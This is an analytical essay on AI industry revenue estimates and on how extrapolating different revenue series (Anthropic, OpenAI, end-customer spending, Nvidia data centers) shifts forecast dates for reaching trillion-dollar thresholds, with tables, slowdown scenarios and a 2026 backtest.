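The four figures also grow at very different rates. Menlo Ventures says business spending grew 3.2x in 2025. Gartner forecast a 1.7x rise to $2.5 trillion in 2026, and IDC expects growth of about 1.3x a year through 2028. A tenfold rise takes two years at Menlo's rate and more than nine at IDC's. By comparison, a fortyfold difference in level shifts the forecast by 3.4 years if revenue triples annually.

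Menlo has changed what it counts. Its earlier reports included spending on inference (running finished models), but the $11.5 billion it now gives for 2024 does not. A forecaster who takes the 2024 figure from the older report and the 2025 figure from the new one will get the wrong growth rate.

### Dubach's floor

Dubach also calculated AI revenue using only company filings and dollar figures that executives gave on earnings calls. After removing overlapping sales, he found $63.2 billion a year, or $72.5 billion with server makers and part of the cloud company CoreWeave included. He wanted a figure that lenders could compare with the roughly $690 billion that large technology companies planned to invest in 2026. The lower figure is 9.2% of that amount.

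Server makers such as Dell report about $73 billion a year in AI sales, but most of that is the price of chips that Nvidia and other designers have already counted. Dubach subtracts the chips, which leaves $7.25 billion. Cloud revenue can also be counted twice, since CoreWeave earned 67% of its revenue from Microsoft, which then resold the computing power.

The floor excludes OpenAI's and Anthropic's own revenue because both companies were private and neither had published accounts by May 2026. But Dubach also subtracts $11 billion from Microsoft's AI revenue because it overlaps with OpenAI's. That subtraction is correct for his $100–135 billion range, which includes OpenAI's revenue, but in the floor it leaves the $11 billion uncounted. Adding it back would raise the floor to about $74 billion.

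Dubach says he removed another $7 billion that Amazon and Google share with Anthropic. But the parts he lists add up to $63 billion only if they include Amazon's full $15 billion, so he seems not to have made this deduction. The gap is larger when he goes from Gartner's total to IDC's, because the deductions he lists fall $82 billion short of the $1,171 billion difference. That shortfall is more than the whole floor, although it is only 7% of the difference.

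The last step, from the floor to Menlo's $37 billion, depends largely on coincidence. Dubach removes about $26 billion for sales outside the United States and for AI that isn't generative. But Microsoft and Amazon provide $41 billion of the floor, much of it probably from cloud services that Menlo excludes, while Menlo includes payments to labs that the floor leaves out. The floor also uses run rates from early 2026, while Menlo's figure is for calendar 2025. At the growth rate of Microsoft's AI business, the eight months between them would alone account for the whole difference.

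### Comparing the two studies

Dubach's floor of $63–73 billion and Exponential View's $110 billion measure different things. Exponential View includes private labs, consumers and training costs, but leaves out China. Dubach includes Alibaba and Baidu, as well as older forms of AI at companies such as Palantir, but excludes nearly everything that customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic directly. Exponential View's figure is also a twelve-month total, while Dubach's is made up mostly of run rates.

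Dubach's wider sum of suppliers is a closer match. Its midpoint is $123 billion a year for early 2026, and Exponential View's figures imply a run rate of $120–130 billion in the first quarter. The agreement is encouraging, but both studies rely on press reports for private companies, and their differences in scope may partly cancel out. Dubach also used a $19 billion run rate for Anthropic, which had announced more than $30 billion by his mid-May cutoff. Using $30 billion would raise his midpoint to about $134 billion.

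Only Exponential View's study gives a growth rate that a forecaster can extend. Dubach's floor is a single measurement, and it could rise in a later edition just because more companies had started publishing their AI revenue. He expects it to reach $90–100 billion if Google, Meta, Oracle and a few others begin giving dollar figures within a year of May 2026. An increase from $63 billion to $95 billion would look like 1.5x growth even if customers had not spent any more.

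## How many years the choice of series moves the date

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a reader asked why the group trusted revenue less than its own model. The reader argued that revenue is harder to game than a benchmark and has a clearer endpoint, the size of the world economy. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, replied by asking which revenue the reader would extrapolate, since OpenAI's and Nvidia's give different results. Lifland also thought constant growth was a bad assumption, because startups usually slow down as they get bigger. The record of earlier startups didn't seem to help either, because none of them grew to the size of the world economy, so their history would imply that AGI never arrives.

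Another commenter thought companies serving AI to end users were the most useful indicators. Most companies don't dramatically improve their products repeatedly after their first success, so if OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing quickly for years, each new generation of models was probably useful in new ways. The commenter suggested watching whether the two companies' revenue could still more than double every year at levels like $100 billion. Daniel Kokotajlo mostly agreed with Lifland, but saw no huge difference between extrapolating revenue and extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete, and said a weighted mix of both would be ideal.

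Lifland was right about OpenAI and Nvidia at the time. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning $21 billion a year and growing 3.4x annually, and at that rate it would reach $100 trillion in late 2032. Nvidia's data-center sales were running at $205 billion a year and growing 1.66x annually, and would reach $100 trillion in late 2037. A year later, the same calculation gives dates only a month apart, because Nvidia's growth has sped up and OpenAI's has slowed down. The larger disagreement is now between OpenAI and Anthropic, even though both sell AI to end users.

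### Dates from the past year's growth

The dates in this section are calculations rather than forecasts. They assume that each series will grow at a constant rate, which none has done so far. Revenue is in billions of dollars a year.

| Series | Level | Growth over the past year | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 81 | 11.6x | November 2027 | October 2028 | September 2029 |
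| OpenAI | 50 | 2.9x | August 2029 | October 2031 | December 2033 |
| Both labs, gross | 151 | 5.5x | December 2027 | April 2029 | August 2030 |
| End-customer revenue | 345 | 4.2x | July 2027 | March 2029 | October 2030 |
| Microsoft's AI business | 37 | 2.23x | May 2030 | March 2033 | February 2036 |
| Nvidia data centers | 430 | 2.10x | October 2027 | December 2030 | January 2034 |

Most of the levels are for the end of October 2026. Nvidia's is for the middle of its latest quarter, in September, and Microsoft's is for the end of March. Interpolating between known figures gives about $7 billion for Anthropic and about $17 billion for OpenAI in October 2025. The combined row includes OpenAI's cloud sales at full value, using the $70 billion figure that Mills explained, but its growth is based on the revenue each lab reports.

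Microsoft is a poor substitute for cloud AI revenue as a whole because its growth depends partly on how much work OpenAI gives to other providers, so the rest of this section leaves it out. Without Microsoft, the dates for reaching $1 trillion span 2.1 years, those for $10 trillion span 3.0 years, and those for $100 trillion span 4.3 years. Including Microsoft would widen the last range to 6.4 years.

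Which series reaches a revenue threshold first also depends on the threshold. End-customer revenue is the first to reach $1 trillion because it starts high and still grows quickly. Nvidia's revenue starts even higher, but it is second to reach $1 trillion and last to reach $100 trillion. Anthropic's extrapolated revenue overtakes Nvidia's at a little over $1 trillion.

Some of these dates contradict each other. Anthropic reaches $10 trillion five months before end-customer revenue does, although Anthropic's sales are part of end-customer revenue. The two labs together reach $100 trillion two months before the industry that contains them. On these extrapolations, Anthropic's revenue would overtake the entire industry's in April 2028, at about $2.7 trillion a year. Either Anthropic's growth has to slow before then or the industry's has to speed up.

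### Dates from the latest quarter's growth

Measuring growth over the latest quarter instead of the past year moves the labs' dates by years but Nvidia's by only a month or two. The table uses the same starting levels. For the labs, it shows the latest quarter's growth both in booked revenue, from the second quarter to the third, and in run rate, over the three months to the end of October.

| Series and measure | Growth, annualized | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
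|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, booked revenue | 4.7x | June 2028 | December 2029 | June 2031 |
| Anthropic, run rate | 2.4x | September 2029 | May 2032 | December 2034 |
| OpenAI, booked revenue | 5.0x | September 2028 | February 2030 | July 2031 |
| OpenAI, run rate | 2.4x | April 2030 | November 2032 | July 2035 |
| Both labs, booked revenue | 4.7x | January 2028 | July 2029 | January 2031 |
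| Both labs, run rate | 2.4x | December 2028 | August 2031 | April 2034 |
| Nvidia data centers | 2.14x | October 2027 | November 2030 | November 2033 |

Extrapolating Anthropic's revenue to $100 trillion gives a date between September 2029 and December 2034, depending only on how the forecaster measures its recent growth. That range of more than five years is wider than the gap between any two series in the first table. Anthropic's booked revenue and run rate give dates 3.5 years apart because the booked figures still include the end of its surge in the spring and early summer.

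Extrapolating OpenAI's booked revenue gives an earlier date than extrapolating its growth over the past year, while extrapolating its run rate gives a later one. A forecaster could therefore use OpenAI's latest quarter to argue that its revenue growth is speeding up or slowing down, depending on which series they use.

Nvidia's growth has been much steadier. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that total revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter and data-center revenue rose slightly more. Either rate compounds to a little over 2x a year, almost the same as growth over the past twelve months.

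Extrapolating growth from the last three months instead of the past year reverses the order in which the series reach $100 trillion. Nvidia then arrives first, in November 2033, instead of more than four years after Anthropic, and all four series in the table arrive within about 20 months of each other. End-customer revenue has no reliable quarterly growth figure because the June and October estimates come from different editions of the same study.

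Over a longer window, the series again give different dates. Since the end of 2023, Anthropic's revenue has grown about 10.6x a year, the two labs' combined revenue 4.3x, and OpenAI's 3.1x. Nvidia's data-center revenue has grown about 1.9x a year since the quarter that ended in January 2024. At those rates, Anthropic's revenue would reach $100 trillion in November 2029 and Nvidia's data-center revenue in March 2035.

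Part of the difference between the labs and Nvidia comes from the units. According to Epoch AI's Josh You and a colleague, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. This is faster than Nvidia's revenue has grown, because each dollar buys more computing power every year. Since the $100 trillion threshold is in dollars, the growth rate has to be in dollars too. Applying 2.5x to Nvidia's sales instead of 2.1x would move the date 17 months earlier.

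### Matching the threshold to the series

The first table applies the same thresholds to a single lab, two labs and a whole industry, which makes them too high for the smaller series. If very capable AI would make the industry earn $100 trillion a year, a lab with a quarter of the industry's revenue would earn only $25 trillion.

In general, if a lab has a share s of the industry's revenue, its threshold should be s times the industry's. This brings its date forward by

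ln(1/s) / ln(g)

years, where g is the lab's own growth factor. The next table does this for a $100 trillion industry, using each series' current share of end-customer revenue.

| Series | Current share | Matched threshold | Date for $100 trillion | Date for matched threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23% | $23 trillion | September 2029 | February 2029 |
| Both labs, gross | 44% | $44 trillion | August 2030 | February 2030 |
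| End-customer revenue | 100% | $100 trillion | October 2030 | October 2030 |
| OpenAI | 14% | $14 trillion | December 2033 | February 2032 |

The shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to less than 44% because OpenAI's own row leaves out the cloud providers' part of its sales. OpenAI's date moves the most, by 22 months, because it has the smallest share and the slowest growth in the table.

Matching thresholds reduces the spread from 4.2 years to 3.0 for a $100 trillion industry, from 3.0 years to 1.8 for a $10 trillion industry, and from 2.1 years to just over half a year for a $1 trillion industry. The series' different sizes therefore explain most of the disagreement about the $1 trillion date, but less than a third at $100 trillion.

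The rest of the difference in dates comes from different growth rates. If each company's threshold assumes that its share of industry revenue stays fixed, every series has to multiply by the same amount, about 290-fold for a $100 trillion industry. Anthropic would take 2.3 years to do this at 11.6x a year, and OpenAI would take 5.3 years at 2.9x a year.

If the labs kept the shares in the table, they would all grow at the industry's rate, and every series would reach its threshold in October 2030. The dates still differ because the extrapolated growth rates imply that market shares change. Anthropic would have to grow much faster than the industry for more than two years to reach its matched threshold in February 2029, which contradicts the assumption that its share stays at 23%.

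A forecaster who starts with a revenue threshold for a single lab can convert it to an equivalent threshold for the whole industry. Larsen's highest threshold was $10 trillion for the leading company. At Anthropic's current share, that corresponds to an industry total of about $43 trillion, which end-customer revenue reaches in March 2030. Extrapolating Anthropic's own revenue to $10 trillion gives a date 17 months earlier.

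Nvidia is harder to match because its data-center sales are larger than end-customer revenue. At the current ratio of about 1.25 between the two, its threshold would be $125 trillion and its date would move from January to May 2034. That ratio can't last, though, since AI customers eventually have to pay for the chips. If Nvidia received $15 of every $100 that customers spent, like the chip designer in the earlier example, its threshold would be $15 trillion and its date would be June 2031. The choice between these two ratios moves the date by almost three years. Including Nvidia at its current ratio would make the total spread of dates wider than it was before matching, because Nvidia's high sales had partly offset its slow growth.

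### The same slowdown for every series

None of these series can grow at its current rate forever, so a useful check is whether they still give different dates if all of them slow down. One way to model the slowdown is to reduce the logarithm of each series' annual growth factor by the same percentage every year. With a 10% reduction, the two labs' combined revenue would grow 5.5x in the first year, 4.6x in the second and 4.0x in the third, while Nvidia's sales would grow 2.10x, 1.95x and 1.82x.

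The table gives the dates for $100 trillion, without matching the thresholds.

| Series | No slowdown | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2029 | February 2030 | September 2030 |
| Both labs, gross | August 2030 | May 2031 | April 2033 |
| End-customer revenue | October 2030 | August 2031 | October 2033 |
| OpenAI | December 2033 | September 2038 | Never |
| Nvidia data centers | January 2034 | April 2039 | Never |

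With a 10% slowdown, the order of the dates stays the same, but the spread between them grows from 4.3 years to 9.2. With a 20% slowdown, OpenAI's revenue levels off at around $10 trillion and Nvidia's at around $18 trillion, so neither ever reaches $100 trillion.

In a test like this, a common slowdown lengthens every wait by the same rule, so the series that give longer waits without it still do with it. Longer waits increase by more years because they include more years of reduced growth. Adding a common slowdown therefore makes the choice of series matter more, without helping to decide which one to use.

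The dates for the lowest threshold, $1 trillion, are much less sensitive to a slowdown. A 10% slowdown spreads them over 2.4 years instead of 2.1. End-customer revenue still reaches $1 trillion in July 2027, before the first reduction takes effect.

An ordinary slowdown would be steeper than either of these. The one You and Bye describe reduces the logarithm by about 40% a year. If every series slowed that much each year, with no minimum growth rate, none would reach $100 trillion. Anthropic's revenue would level off at about $37 trillion, end-customer revenue at about $12 trillion and OpenAI's at about $700 billion.

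The more serious problem with the test is that the series haven't slowed by the same amount so far. Anthropic's annual growth rate fell from 11.6x over the past year to 2.4x over the last three months, OpenAI's fell from 2.9x to 2.4x, and Nvidia's hardly changed. The dates moved closer together because the fastest-growing series slowed the most.

Anthropic's spending on computing power is a reason to expect its revenue growth to stay closer to the others'. This spending has grown about 4x a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It was more than ten times Anthropic's revenue of $41 million in 2023, but had fallen to about 59 cents per dollar of revenue by the third quarter of 2026. If spending kept growing 4x a year and revenue 11.6x, Anthropic would be spending only 20 cents per dollar of revenue after one year and 7 cents after two.

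Better models could make such a drop possible, but Anthropic's price cuts make it harder. OpenAI's computing costs have grown about 3x a year, close to its revenue growth, so its revenue curve doesn't depend on the same kind of improvement. If Anthropic's revenue grew only 4x a year from now on, it would reach $100 trillion at the end of 2031, two years before OpenAI's rather than more than four.

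Large companies don't always slow quickly, though. Aaron Staley, a commenter on LessWrong, wrote that Nvidia kept doubling its revenue every year after passing a run rate of $100 billion. This slightly overstates its growth, since its data-center sales have grown about 1.9x a year since the quarter that ended in January 2025. Nvidia has still come close to the mark that the commenter in the 2025 exchange proposed for AI companies, but it did so by selling to those companies and their suppliers. Fast growth at $100 billion is therefore weaker evidence of AI's usefulness when the growing company is a supplier.

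### How the series did in 2026

Another way to test the method is to extend each series from the end of 2025 to October 31, 2026. In the table, the growth rates for Anthropic and OpenAI are Epoch AI's fits from early 2026, and the combined rate is the two labs' growth during 2025. Nvidia's row starts from the quarter that ended in January 2026, uses its growth over the previous year, and ends with the quarter ending in October. Revenue is in billions of dollars a year.

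| Series | Starting level | Assumed growth | Projected | Actual | Actual compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 10x | 61 | 81 | 1.5 months ahead |
| OpenAI | 21 | 3.4x | 58 | 50 | 1.5 months behind |
| Both labs, as reported | 30 | 4.7x | 109 | 131 | 1.4 months ahead |
| Nvidia data centers | 249 | 1.75x | 379 | 430 | 2.7 months ahead |

All four projections did well. Nvidia's had the smallest error as a share of actual sales, about 12%, but the largest error in time, because a slower-growing series takes longer to make up the same percentage error.

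More cautious methods did worse for Anthropic. Epoch AI's alternative fit, with growth of 7x a year after July 2025, would have put Anthropic at $46 billion. The company's own expectation of 4x growth or less, if it applied to run rate, would have put it at no more than $29 billion. For OpenAI, the reported budget of 2.2x growth implies $41 billion, which was too low by about as much as the 3.4x curve was too high.

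The curves would have looked much less accurate if the test had been run three months earlier. At the end of July, the same method would have put Anthropic at $34 billion, when it was actually earning $65 billion, and the two labs together at $74 billion instead of $105 billion. That result would have suggested that revenue extrapolation was far too cautious. Anthropic first grew far faster than its curve and then slowed, which brought it back toward the projection.

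Extrapolating from a short window would also have gone wrong in the spring. The two labs' combined revenue was $55 billion at the end of March, after growing at about 11x a year in the first quarter. At that rate it would have passed $220 billion by the end of October. At 2025's growth rate of 4.7x, it would have reached $136 billion, which is within 4% of the actual figure. This is some reason not to rely too heavily on the latest 2.4x either. But OpenAI's slowdown at the end of 2023 lasted, so extrapolating from the older growth rate then would have been badly wrong.

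Human forecasts were mostly too low. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. The $90 billion forecast implied 3x growth during 2026, while the simple curve, at 4.7x, gives $141 billion for the end of the year. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the superforecasters if they answered before the figures for 2025 were complete.

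Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, made a similar mistake a year earlier. In December 2024 she registered predictions for the end of 2025 in a survey with five questions about benchmarks and one about AI revenue. She scored them in a post on Planned Obsolescence and found the benchmark predictions somewhat too high and the revenue prediction much too low. Forecasters who expected an ordinary slowdown have underestimated revenue for two years in a row.

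Ten months of data are enough to rule out the idea that AI revenue was about to level off at the start of 2026, but not to show which series will stay on its curve the longest. The labs' combined revenue rose 4.4-fold between January and October, which on a logarithmic scale is less than a fifth of the more than 3,000-fold rise from $30 billion to $100 trillion. The four results also aren't independent, because the same demand for coding agents raised Anthropic's revenue, the combined total and probably Nvidia's sales.

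A bet on the Effective Altruism Forum will provide another test in 2027. One participant bet that Anthropic would reach $200 billion in annualized revenue by June 1, 2027, or book $50 billion in the second quarter of that year, and put the chance at about 60–70%. Anthropic needs to grow about 4.7x a year from $81 billion to reach the first target. If it keeps growing at 2.4x a year, its run rate will be about $135 billion by then, and at the past year's 11.6x it would be almost $340 billion. The second target is slightly easier, requiring growth of about 4.2x a year from the third quarter of 2026.
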